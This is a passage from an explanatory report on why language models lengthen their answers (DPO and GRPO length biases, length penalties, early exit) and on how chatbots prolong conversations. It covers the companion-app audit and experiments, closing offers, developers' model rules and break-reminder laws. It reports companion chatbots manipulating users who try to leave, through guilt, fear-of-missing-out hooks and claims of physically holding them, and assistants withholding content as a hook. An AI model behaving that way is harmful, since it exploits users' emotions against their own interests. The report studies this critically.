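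Ferrara and colleagues also proved that no such method can tell from the votes alone whether length deserves the reward or all the raters share a bias toward it, a question ALBM left open too. Raising every rater's bias by some amount and lowering the reward for long answers by the same amount leaves the predicted votes unchanged. By default, BA-DPO resolves the question by starting from the reference model's habits, but a developer can set a different target.

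Raters in MultiPref favoured Markdown almost exactly as strongly as they favoured length, yet DPO barely increased the use of Markdown. One possible explanation is that DPO's objective sums over tokens, so length affects it more than a few formatting symbols do.

Dividing by length has had mixed results too. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 versions of DPO, five times each, and tested it on grade-school maths. Only SimPO differed significantly from the original DPO, and it scored 11.5 points lower. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, SimPO came first, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Li compared accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether any variant saved tokens.

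*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) divided each answer's log ratio by its length in its own version of DPO and found significantly worse results on two chat benchmarks. It attributes part of the problem to the division effectively reducing $\beta$. For a 100-token answer, the division has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 100. Developers can compensate with a larger $\beta$. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a setup for OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open models, that keeps the reference model, divides by length in the same way and uses $\beta = 5$. This is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.05 in ordinary DPO for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

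Another option is to filter the data and leave the loss unchanged. *Olmo 3* (2025) built many of its preference pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. The large model also wrote more, so training on these pairs rewarded length as well as quality. For the chat model, the team kept only conversational pairs whose two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They tried several cut-offs and chose between the resulting models by comparing benchmark scores and answer lengths and by reading the output. The filter is simple, but it also discards pairs in which the longer answer was preferred for its quality. In the earlier puncture example, the complete answer is 220 tokens longer than the one that omits finding the glass, so the filter would remove that pair.

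### GRPO and the division by length

GRPO has a different flaw, which comes from dividing by length. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward compared with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If half the answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Standard GRPO divides the advantage by the answer's length, so each token receives $A_i/|y_i|$. A wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.001.

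Suppose two wrong answers share their first 99 tokens, but one stops at token 100 and the other continues to token 1,000. Training pushes down the probability of the stop token with a weight of 0.01, and that of the token that continued the longer answer with a weight of 0.001. Continuing therefore becomes more likely relative to stopping at that position, even though both answers were wrong.

The effect reverses for correct answers, because a short answer gets a larger boost per token. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO therefore favours shorter output when it trains only on correct answers and longer output when it trains only on wrong ones. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method with the same feature produced longer output when it learned from both correct and wrong answers than when it learned from correct ones alone. The effect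 can be small early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to 100 grade-school maths questions had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones were still at 212.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, so every token of a wrong answer to a given question is discouraged equally, whatever the answer's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never answers correctly. The team found the same division by answer length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, some of which predated GRPO. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm whose formula doesn't contain that division.

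Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths, using GRPO and Dr. GRPO separately. Answers lengthened under both methods while the reward was rising. Once the reward began to level off, answers kept lengthening under GRPO but largely stopped doing so under Dr. GRPO. On five test sets, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy. The paper shows these differences as curves and doesn't give token counts.

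The paper's headline figure comes from a separate run, in which a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight processors solved 43.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a US competition exam, up from 16.7%. Liu and colleagues compared this model with other teams' models, not with a matching GRPO run, so the result shows that the corrected method works but not how much the correction contributed.

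Dividing by length also can't explain all the growth in reasoning models' answers. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with the model it started from. Correct answers grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, although dividing by length should have favoured shorter correct answers. The comparison is rough because the questions R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder, but something else must have lengthened the correct answers.

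Larger training runs have since used Dr. GRPO's changes. The Olmo 3 team also dropped the standard deviation and divided the loss by the total number of tokens in the batch, which likewise gives tokens in long and short answers the same weight.

### Why reasoning grows without a bias

In reasoning models, the part that usually grows is the working, and not necessarily the visible answer that YapBench measures.

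Extra reasoning can raise the chance of a correct answer, and a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize the added length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of reasoning, that such a reward leads to overthinking regardless of the training algorithm. Correcting GRPO's arithmetic removes an artificial incentive to write more, but giving the model a reason to stop still requires a length limit or an explicit length penalty in addition to the correctness reward.

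Longer answers also spread from hard questions to easy ones. If every answer in a group is correct, every reward equals the group's mean and all the advantages are zero, so the question gives GRPO no training signal. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that answers to such questions lengthened anyway. It tracked words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin another round of checking and so lengthen the answer. Training on hard questions made these words more likely on easy ones too, because the same model answers both.

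The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes the outcome as a mismatch between effort and difficulty. Reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems for little gain, yet they reason too little on complex ones. Across many studies, accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

### Charging correct answers for their length

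The usual penalty applies only to correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard form, where $\ell$ is the length and $\alpha$ a small price per token:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha\ell & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer scores zero at any length, so the model can't gain by giving up quickly. As long as $\alpha\ell$ stays below 1, a correct answer always scores more than a wrong one. The previous section's penalties on learned rewards lack this safeguard.

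*Think Dense, Not Long* nevertheless reports that this kind of penalty often lowers accuracy, and one of the two causes it names is a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the question. A small example shows how that can happen. The price is 0.0001 per token, the model writes four answers to each question, and the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, as in Dr. GRPO:

| Question | Answer | Tokens | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
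|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Correct | 1,000 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Easier | Correct | 1,000 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Easier | Correct | 6,000 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Easier | Wrong | 3,000 | −0.75 | −0.55 |
| Harder | Correct | 6,000 | +0.75 | +0.30 |
| Harder | Wrong (three answers) | Any | −0.25 | −0.10 |

On the easier question, the length penalty makes training discourage a correct answer because it was long. This is intended if the extra 5,000 tokens were wasted, but not if they contained a useful check. On the harder question, the penalty removes more than half of the only successful answer's advantage, so the model learns less from the attempt it most needs to repeat.

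Restoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore the full training signal for the hard answer, but it would also exaggerate small length differences on easy questions. If a group consists of two correct answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, their rewards are 0.90 and 0.89. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group.

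*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits a model's reasoning into steps, estimates how much each one contributes, and concentrates the penalty on those that contribute little. Very small steps distort the estimates, while very large ones mix useful and useless text.

Simpler methods change the training examples. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) collected several correct solutions to each problem and used DPO with the shortest as the preferred answer and the longest as the rejected one. This shortened the reasoning at only one of the learning rates tried. DPO, which doubled the length of answers in Park and colleagues' work, can therefore also shorten answers when the shorter one in each pair is preferred.

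All these methods share a drawback for safety, because pressure to keep written reasoning short may leave the people who oversee a model less of it to read.

### Token budgets and early exit

A token budget sets a target length instead of penalizing every token. In L1, a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck, the prompt states how many tokens to think for, and the reward falls as the reasoning departs from that number. The user can then allow more tokens for a hard problem, but someone has to judge how hard the problem is before the model has worked on it. The Olmo 3 team tried a length-control reward based on this work and didn't find that it improved later performance.

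Early-exit methods determine when to stop while the model is reasoning, and end the reasoning once the answer has settled. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures how much reasoning such a method could save. It cuts completed reasoning at successive points, has the model answer from each shortened version and records how often the answer is correct. The earliest point with the highest accuracy becomes the reference. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time with no reasoning, 90% after 1,000 tokens, 90% after 2,000 and 80% after the full 4,000. The reference is then 1,000 tokens, and the remaining 3,000 take extra time and lower accuracy by 10 percentage points.

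A working system can't find this point in the same way, because it doesn't know the right answer and can't look ahead. The method also probably overstates the accuracy lost by continuing, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to look better than it is. *To Reason but Not to Stop* found that a model's own stopping signal doesn't give much warning either. An exit rule therefore needs another sign that the answer has settled, such as the model giving the same answer at several points in a row.

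### What shorter reasoning costs

A hard cap shows what happens when reasoning stops before it is finished. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1, with caps of 8,000 and 3,000 tokens:

| Test | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Accuracy at 3,000 tokens | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 10.0% | 70% |
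| AMC | 68.4% | 26.2% | 62% |
| OlympiadBench | 47.7% | 23.1% | 52% |
| Minerva Math | 35.9% | 23.0% | 36% |
| MATH500 | 88.1% | 60.1% | 32% |

The R1-based model lost 70% of its accuracy on AIME, its hardest test, and about a third on MATH500, its easiest. Its average across the five tests was 54.7% with an 8,000-token limit and 28.5% with a 3,000-token limit. Much of this loss comes from cutting off a model that hadn't learned to work within the limit. Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained with a 3,000-token limit, scored 43.3% on AIME and averaged 51.4% across the same tests. The two models differ in more than their limits, but the comparison suggests that training a model to be brief reduces accuracy far less than cutting off a model that wasn't trained to be.

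Gentler interventions can shorten answers without lowering average accuracy. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) penalised words that mark overthinking in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over five tests of maths, science and programming, the average output fell from 11,200 to 10,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.7%. A version of the model compressed to save memory reasoned at greater length, and the penalty shortened its output by 23% and raised its accuracy by about two percentage points. Penalising random words had little effect on length or accuracy.

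Most of the uncompressed model's gain came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which accuracy rose from 30.8% to 39.4%. Accuracy on the other four tests rose by about half a point on average. On AIME, output became 15% shorter and accuracy rose by about one point, so there was no sign that a penalty of this strength harmed performance on hard problems. But the model solved only a quarter of the AIME problems to begin with. A stronger penalty would do the most damage on problems the model can solve only with very long reasoning, and these make up too small a part of the five-test average for it to reveal a loss on them.

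## Closing offers and messages that resist a goodbye

A length penalty does little to stop a chatbot from prolonging a conversation one short sentence at a time. The best evidence of this behaviour comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recorded how six such apps responded to goodbyes, then tested in experiments whether the responses kept people talking.

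### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The team first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 common phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". A farewell appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 11.8% of those from an earlier study of loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, so the heaviest users give a chatbot the most chances to object to their leaving.

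In the main audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot. The team then sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the chatbot's next reply. They opened a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app couldn't draw on earlier chats, and collected 200 replies from each app.

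Two of the researchers read the replies, drew up six categories of what they call emotional manipulation, and sorted the replies independently. Their agreement was between 0.91 and 1 (perfect agreement) for every app. They therefore applied the categories consistently, but users may not have called the same replies manipulative.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
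| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Writes as if the user can't leave without its permission | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3.2% |

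The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and 0% for Flourish.

Accounts of the study give different figures. The first version of the paper reported manipulation in 43% of 1,200 farewells across six apps. The October 2025 version reports 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish's 200 replies would lower the figure to 31.2%, so leaving them out does not explain the drop from 43%.

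### Do the replies keep people talking?

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments and registered an analysis plan for each before collecting data. In the first, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five messages modelled on those in the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

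The third experiment measured the risk to the company. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app. The exchange ended with one of the same five messages or a neutral one, and participants rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows both sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
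|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five messages kept people longer than the neutral one. The widely quoted 14-fold rise comes from the fear-of-missing-out message, in which Jessie accepted the goodbye but wanted to say "one more thing". That is the increase over the neutral reply, so the total was nearly 16 times as high. Both numbers look dramatic because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. People who got the fear-of-missing-out message sent about three and a half more short messages and stayed 82 seconds longer.

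Participants also rated how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, and the team estimated how much of the effect each emotion explained. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending an angry reply and then leaving. Enjoyment explained none of the effect, and neither did guilt, even though in one message Jessie pleaded that it existed solely for the user. The team had expected the result for guilt, because a 15-minute acquaintance may be too short to make anyone feel guilty. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might react differently.

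Many people who kept chatting after a manipulative reply were still trying to leave. The team read 250 conversations in which the participant had written at least once more after such a reply. In about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. When a chatbot claimed to grab one participant's arm, the participant offered to come back after eight in the evening.

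The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out message with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The message worked equally well after either length of chat, so it doesn't need much of a relationship to work. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged.

The experiments are sound, but the goodbyes were somewhat artificial because the software told participants to say they were leaving when they hadn't decided to. The tactics might work less well on someone who needs to sleep and better on someone attached to the companion. Each tactic was also represented by a single message, so the ranking in the table may depend as much on the wording as on the tactic.

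The results on quitting are more worrying for users than for companies. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond made people significantly more likely to say they would leave the app and warn others about it. The fear-of-missing-out message had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that looked only at these numbers would choose that message, because people tolerate it and it kept them longest. However, people were stating their intentions about an imaginary app, and real users who see the same message every night may tire of it.

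### Closing offers from ordinary assistants

De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, so the 37.4% figure can't be applied to those assistants. General assistants rarely beg users to stay. When they prolong a conversation, they usually do so with a closing offer, made before the user has shown any sign of leaving.

The nearest widely cited measurement is the "user retention" score in a benchmark of dark patterns, the design tricks that steer people against their own intentions. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, gave 14 models 660 prompts in six categories and had three other models judge the replies. On average, 77% of replies in the retention category showed the pattern:

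| Model | Replies marked for user retention |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% |

For this category, the judges decided whether the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship, which the prompts asked for. In one example, the user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend right now". A reply can count as retention without containing an offer or a question, and one that ends with three offers may not count if its tone is cool. The 77% therefore measures how often models that are now old were friendly to people who asked for friendship, not how often ordinary answers end with something meant to keep the user talking.

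YapBench counts closing offers only as part of the total excess length. A direct measure could reuse its prompts, which can be answered in one line, and record how many replies add an offer or question after the answer. Someone would still have to judge which of those offers were worth making.

### A useful next step and a hook

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter giving notice to a landlord. The chatbot writes the letter and could end in either of these ways:

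- "I've left the moving date blank because it depends on the notice period in your lease. If you tell me the period, I can work out the earliest date."
- "There's one sentence most tenants forget, and it can decide whether you get your deposit back. Want to know what it is?"

The first reply is a useful next step. It points out a gap in the letter, explains why the chatbot can't fill it alone, and lets the tenant look up the lease and finish the letter without sending another message. The second is a hook. If the sentence matters, it belonged in the letter, and the chatbot has held it back so that the tenant has to ask. Like Jessie's "one more thing", it tells the person they're missing something and makes them send another message to find out what.

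Most closing offers withhold nothing and are easy to ignore. If a model drafts a letter for a tenant and then offers to make it more formal, the tenant already has the letter and only has to read one extra sentence. Such offers become a nuisance mainly when they appear after every answer.

### Where the behaviour could come from

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish how the apps came to send messages that resist a goodbye. There are four likely explanations, some better supported than others.

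**Training on people's ratings.** A rater who compares two answers may prefer the one that ends with a friendly offer, and never has to deal with the extra turn it invites. Suppose, hypothetically, that raters choose the version with an offer 55% of the time. By the earlier formula, with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of making an offer by about 7.4. A model that made an offer in 10% of its replies would then make one in about 45%. Experiments on answer length have shown that preference training can amplify a small preference like this, but they did not measure how the answers ended.

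**Optimising for time spent.** Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, which gives companies a motive to keep users chatting. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras, was the only app with no manipulative replies. But it also differs from the others in its focus on mental health, and a single app is a weak comparison group. Among the other five, the rate of manipulative replies doesn't closely match how the apps make money. Chai, which carries advertising, had the lowest rate, less than half that of Replika, which carries none. The most common tactic in the apps, premature exit, was also among the weakest at keeping people in the conversation in the experiment. An app tuned purely for time spent would probably have settled on the fear-of-missing-out hook. There is no direct evidence that companies tuned the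 apps for time spent, though these findings don't rule it out.

**Imitating dialogue.** People ask "leaving already?" when a guest gets up to go, and fictional characters often beg someone to stay. A model trained on such text could produce similar lines without any commercial motive behind them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the audit used popular characters picked at random, and a reply in which the chatbot seizes the user's arm reads like role-play. Ordinary assistants could learn to close with an offer from fine-tuning on example answers that end that way. This explanation is plausible, but the audit can't test it.

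An operator is a company or person who builds a product on a developer's model, usually by giving the model standing instructions. Those instructions could tell it to ask a question whenever someone tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues did something close to this when they made Jessie send a reply they had chosen. This shows that it is easy to do, but not that any app does it.

DarkBench helps a little with this last question because Kran and colleagues tested the models without the private instructions that companies add in their consumer apps. The friendliness they found therefore came from training and from the test prompts. Every model received the same prompts, so the gap between 41% and 97% must come mostly from differences between the models. The gap doesn't show which stage of training mattered, and two models from the same company, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, were 43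 points apart.

Anyone with access to the models could gather better evidence. A developer could send the same goodbyes to a model before and after preference training, then with and without an operator's instructions, to see at which step the resistance appears.

### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. The first edition of OpenAI's, described in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), covered length in one line: "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, calls for longer answers on complicated topics, step-by-step advice and sensitive matters, and shorter ones for casual chat and simple factual questions. For example, a model asked for the capital of France should name Paris and not describe French culture.

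The same document covers endings:

- The model's questions should be specific and help it serve the user, "not merely to keep the conversation going".
- When a user signs off, the model should answer in kind. Replying to "Talk to you later!" by asking whether there is anything else it can help with counts as a violation.
- When a user only says thank you, almost the same question is acceptable, and "Talk to you later!" is the violation, because the model would be ending a conversation that the user hadn't ended.

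The rules treat stopping too early and stopping too late as faults, but some of the sample answers don't clearly separate the two. In one approved answer, the model explains planetary orbits in two sentences and then asks whether their precision makes the user wonder about other parts of astronomy. That question seems to serve only to keep the conversation going. An approved answer about adopting a dog ends by offering more information on either option. By contrast, in an approved reply to a birdwatcher, the model asks whether the birds were near trees, bushes or feeders, which would help to identify them. A model trained on all three would learn that a good answer usually ends with a question, whether or not the question is useful.

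OpenAI forbids any relationship between the model and a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people. This rule has the highest level of authority, so neither operators nor users can override it, but they can override the rule about goodbyes, which has a lower level. An operator could therefore tell the model to ask a question after every farewell without breaking the goodbye rule, but a reply that urged the user to prefer the chatbot to their friends would still break the rule about dependence.

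Anthropic relies more on general principles. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its model, Claude, not to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when that isn't in the person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants a piece of code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it, unless they have said they want to improve. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

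Anthropic also says that Claude should not manipulate users against their own interests by creating false urgency, exploiting emotions or making threats, even if an operator asks it to. That would rule out Jessie's plea not to be left, and probably the hook about the tenant's deposit. A routine offer to reformat an answer is harder to rule out under any of these principles, though the document does list needless check-ins during simple tasks and excessive caveats among the habits that make a model annoying.

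A written rule is evidence of what a company intends. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Spec a target, not a claim that the company's models already behave that way. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported that OpenAI had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well models follow each principle. DarkBench can't test compliance, because the models it tested are older than both sets of rules and it doesn't score what the rules say about endings. The audit of companion apps would be easy to repeat with ChatGPT or Claude. A tester could hold four exchanges, say goodbye, and count the replies that do anything other than say goodbye back. A second set of conversations, in which the tester's last message is "thank you" instead of a goodbye, would catch models that passed the first test by rushing every user to leave.

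### The case for warm and proactive replies

Users sometimes welcome behaviour that these studies count against a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Kran and colleagues list humanlike behaviour as a dark pattern, but they also cite research in which it comforted people and helped them open up. If someone asks for a friend after a terrible day, a reply that avoids any hint of friendship to score well serves them poorly.

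The audit's definition of manipulation is broad as well. Its largest category, premature exit, includes remarks that many people would take as ordinary politeness. In the third experiment, people found such a message more manipulative than a flat goodbye, but it didn't make them significantly more likely to quit the app or complain about it. The finding doesn't depend on this category, because without it at least 246 of the 1,000 replies, or about a quarter, would still count as manipulative.

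Proactive replies are easier to defend, because people often don't know what they need to ask. Anthropic wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, and argues that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. The same reasoning justifies the question about the child's weight in the earlier example.

A companion can also say goodbye warmly without trying to keep the user in the conversation. In the first experiment, the neutral reply wished the user a calm and peaceful day, and almost everyone then left.

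The exception is a goodbye that may be a warning. If a user has talked about suicide and then signs off, a cheerful farewell would be wrong, and the model could be right to ask a question that keeps the person talking. In conversations about mental health, OpenAI tells its models never to change the subject or quit the conversation, and to point people in danger to emergency services and crisis lines.

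## Break reminders, time limits and the laws that require them

A company can interrupt a long conversation without changing the model. The app tracks how long someone has been chatting and, after a set time, shows a reminder or closes the chat.

### Reminders in ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. The pop-up pictured in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Users can dismiss it with one click, on either "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". The reminders appear during "long sessions", but the announcement doesn't give a length, and OpenAI planned to keep adjusting the timing.

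In the same announcement, OpenAI says that it doesn't measure success by time spent, and that less time in the app often means the app worked. But the company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it hopes that satisfied users will subscribe. A reminder that ends a session therefore does the company little harm if the person returns the next day.

Anthropic leaves the timing to the user. In July 2026 it released Reflect, a usage dashboard that summarises up to 12 months of chats by topic, type of task and time of use (Anthropic, *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude*, 2026). At launch, Reflect didn't show the total time spent, but Anthropic said it would add this soon. Reflect also occasionally asks questions, such as what the user wants to keep doing without Claude, and offers to discuss the answer with Claude. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you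 that you use Claude too much* notes the irony that a tool for using Claude less starts another conversation with it.

The dashboard comes with two optional controls, neither of which locks the user out. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, a break reminder appears once a person's total time with Claude that day reaches an amount they chose. They can then stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. Quiet hours apply at times and on days the user chooses. Anyone who opens Claude during them sees a reminder that they set the time aside, and has to click "Continue" to go on.

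Character.AI set limits that users can't dismiss, but only for minors. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap. These limits work only if the company correctly identifies which users are minors.

### What the laws require

California, New York and China have laws in force on companion chatbots, and California has passed a second law with strict time limits for children.

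| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Reminder or limit | Rule on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | For reminders, users the operator knows are minors | Break reminder at least every three hours | None |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026; limits start on 1 July 2027 | Under-18s, or all users if the operator doesn't determine their ages | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings | Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot discouraging a child from taking breaks |
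| New York, General Business Law, article 47 | In force since November 2025 | All users of AI companions | Notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | None in the notice rule |
| China, Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | Users of humanlike "emotional interaction services" | Break prompt after two hours of continuous use (draft version) | Providers must not obstruct users who want to leave (draft version) |

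The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also count as companion chatbots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). SB 243 requires a reminder that tells minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

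The same committee's *SB 243* describes a stricter, earlier version of the bill, which included a notice every three hours for users of any age and a duty to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use. The second provision might have covered closing offers and pleas to stay, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

**New York.** The notice in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) has a different purpose, since it doesn't mention taking a break. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, State Assembly member Alex Bores argued that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, whereas California also lets individuals sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact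 Landmark AI Companion Laws*. New York's penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

**China.** Five government agencies published the measures on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins), and the measures took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The two-hour prompt and the exit rule in the table come from a summary of the draft (Mayer Brown, 2026), and the agencies may have changed either one in the final text. The draft also required a pop-up telling users that they were talking to an AI. It had to appear at first use, at each new login and whenever the provider saw signs of excessive use.

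Of these laws, the Chinese draft has the broadest rule on letting users leave. An app without an exit button would clearly break it. A user can still close the app after a chatbot replies sadly to a goodbye, so whether that reply breaks the rule depends on what counts as obstruction.

### California's new limits for children

SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported the bill, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

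*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) by default limits a child to one hour per session with a companion chatbot and two hours a day across all of one company's companion chatbots, and turns off push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place if no parent's account is linked to the child's. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages has to apply the limits to everyone and can lift them only for people it actually knows to be adults, so an adult who never proves their age could also face the two-hour cap.

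The law also regulates what the chatbot writes. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or claiming to be capable of emotion. These rules would cover suggesting that the user is leaving too soon and implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot, two of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The "one more thing" message, which kept people longest in the experiment, fits the rules less well because the chatbot accepts the goodbye and claims no feelings.

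Read literally, SB 1119 may leave California without a required break reminder from January to June 2027. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the break reminder, but delays its own time limits until July 2027. It sets no later date for the deletion, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed.

### Do reminders change behaviour?

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement gives figures on whether people take the breaks. The best available numbers come from other products.

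TikTok introduced a prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day, which they could dismiss by entering a passcode. NPR reported in October 2024, citing internal company documents from a lawsuit, that teenagers' average use had fallen from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. A prompt that many users can override may therefore have almost no effect on average use.

Research on gambling has found similar results. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up that an online casino showed after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. About 0.7% of the sessions that reached that point ended there when the pop-up showed a plain message, and about 1.4% did when it also told players how few people play that long. With either message, more than 98% of sessions continued. Someone 1,000 games into a session is unusually hard to stop, so a reminder might work better on an ordinary chatbot user.

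The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are the closest evidence from chatbots, although they tested replies to a goodbye, not reminders. A reminder may get someone to say goodbye, but a reply from the model that tempts them to stay could undo much of the reminder's effect.

Also, few conversations last long enough to trigger a three-hour reminder. SB 243 doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it's unclear whether a pause for dinner restarts the count. A teenager who chats for 90 minutes every evening spends more than ten hours a week with a chatbot without seeing the required reminder.

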